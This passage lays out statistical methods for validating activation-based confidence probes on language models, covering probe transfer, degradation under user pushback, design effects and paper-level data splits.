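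A probe and a model's stated confidence can also fail independently, so good test results for one are not evidence about the other. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted one probe to a model's accuracy and another to its stated confidence. The two probes' weights were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, so the activations that indicate a right answer have little to do with those that indicate high stated confidence.

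A probe may become less accurate on the same questions as a conversation continues. After a user rejected the model's answer and proposed a wrong one, the ECE of Tran's probe rose from 0.118 to 0.260 and its AUROC fell from 0.848 to 0.649. A tester should therefore collect the test answers in the kind of conversation where people will use the probe.

A new model requires a new probe, because the numbers in its layers have different meanings. When Cho and colleagues moved probes between GPT-2 and an unrelated model, the AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.48. Researchers can fit a new probe by running the old training questions through the new model, but only if they have access to its activations. Companies that offer a model only through a text interface do not provide that access.

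### A validation plan for 120 research questions

Suppose a tester has 120 resolved research questions from 40 papers, three from each, and the errors on questions from the same paper have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4, so the 120 questions count as about 86 independent ones. If the probe assigns every answer a probability of 0.80, a two-sided test with 80% power can detect overconfidence of about 13 points. The next table shows what happens if the tester uses some of the questions to build the probe.

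| Questions kept for the test | Papers | Effective sample size | Smallest detectable overconfidence | Power against ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 40 | 86 | 13 points | 62% |
| 60 | 20 | 43 | 18 points | 39% |
| 30 | 10 | 21 | 26 points | 24% |

Using half of the questions to choose a probe raises the smallest calibration gap the test can detect from 13 to 18 percentage points. Dividing the questions equally among fitting, selection, recalibration and testing raises it to 26 points, the gap for a probe that outputs 80% but is right only 54% of the time.

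The 60 questions used for selection would not even be enough to select reliably. A tester choosing between a calibrated readout and one that is ten points overconfident at 0.80 would pick the wrong one about one time in five with 40 independent questions, and 60 questions from 20 papers provide only slightly more information than that. With dozens of layers and several designs to choose from, the tester would mostly be selecting readouts that scored well by chance.

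A better plan is to build the probe entirely on other questions, such as forecasting questions or experiments from public databases, which exist in the thousands. The tester fits the probe on some of these, chooses its layer and design on others, and recalibrates it on a third group. Using several datasets helps, because Cho and colleagues found that probes trained on just one transferred poorly. Holding out a whole dataset also lets the tester check how well the probe transfers before using it on research questions.

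The tester then freezes the probe and records its weights, the test statistic and the largest acceptable gap before scoring any of the 120 research questions. The model answers each question once, or several times with the answers counted as one cluster. The tester also runs the same test on the model's stated confidence, both in its original form and after recalibration on the same outside data, which requires no extra questions. Because the probe and the stated confidence are scored on the same answers, the tester can report the difference in their Brier scores with an interval that treats each paper as one observation.

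If the tester adjusts a failed probe and retests it on the same 120 questions, those questions become selection data, and an unbiased test requires new ones.

If the outside questions are too different from the research questions, the tester has to train the probe on the research questions, and cross-validation is better than a single split. The tester divides the 40 papers into five groups of eight, fits and selects the probe on four groups, scores the fifth, and repeats this until every question has a probability from a probe that never saw its paper. All 120 questions then contribute to the test, but the test evaluates the procedure for building probes, averaged over five slightly different probes, rather than the final probe fitted to all the questions.

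However the tester splits the questions, all those from one paper have to stay on the same side. If the tester divided the 120 questions at random into two halves, about 30 of the 40 papers would have questions in both. A probe could then do well in the test by recognising papers from its training half, and the result would be little evidence of how it would do on a new paper.
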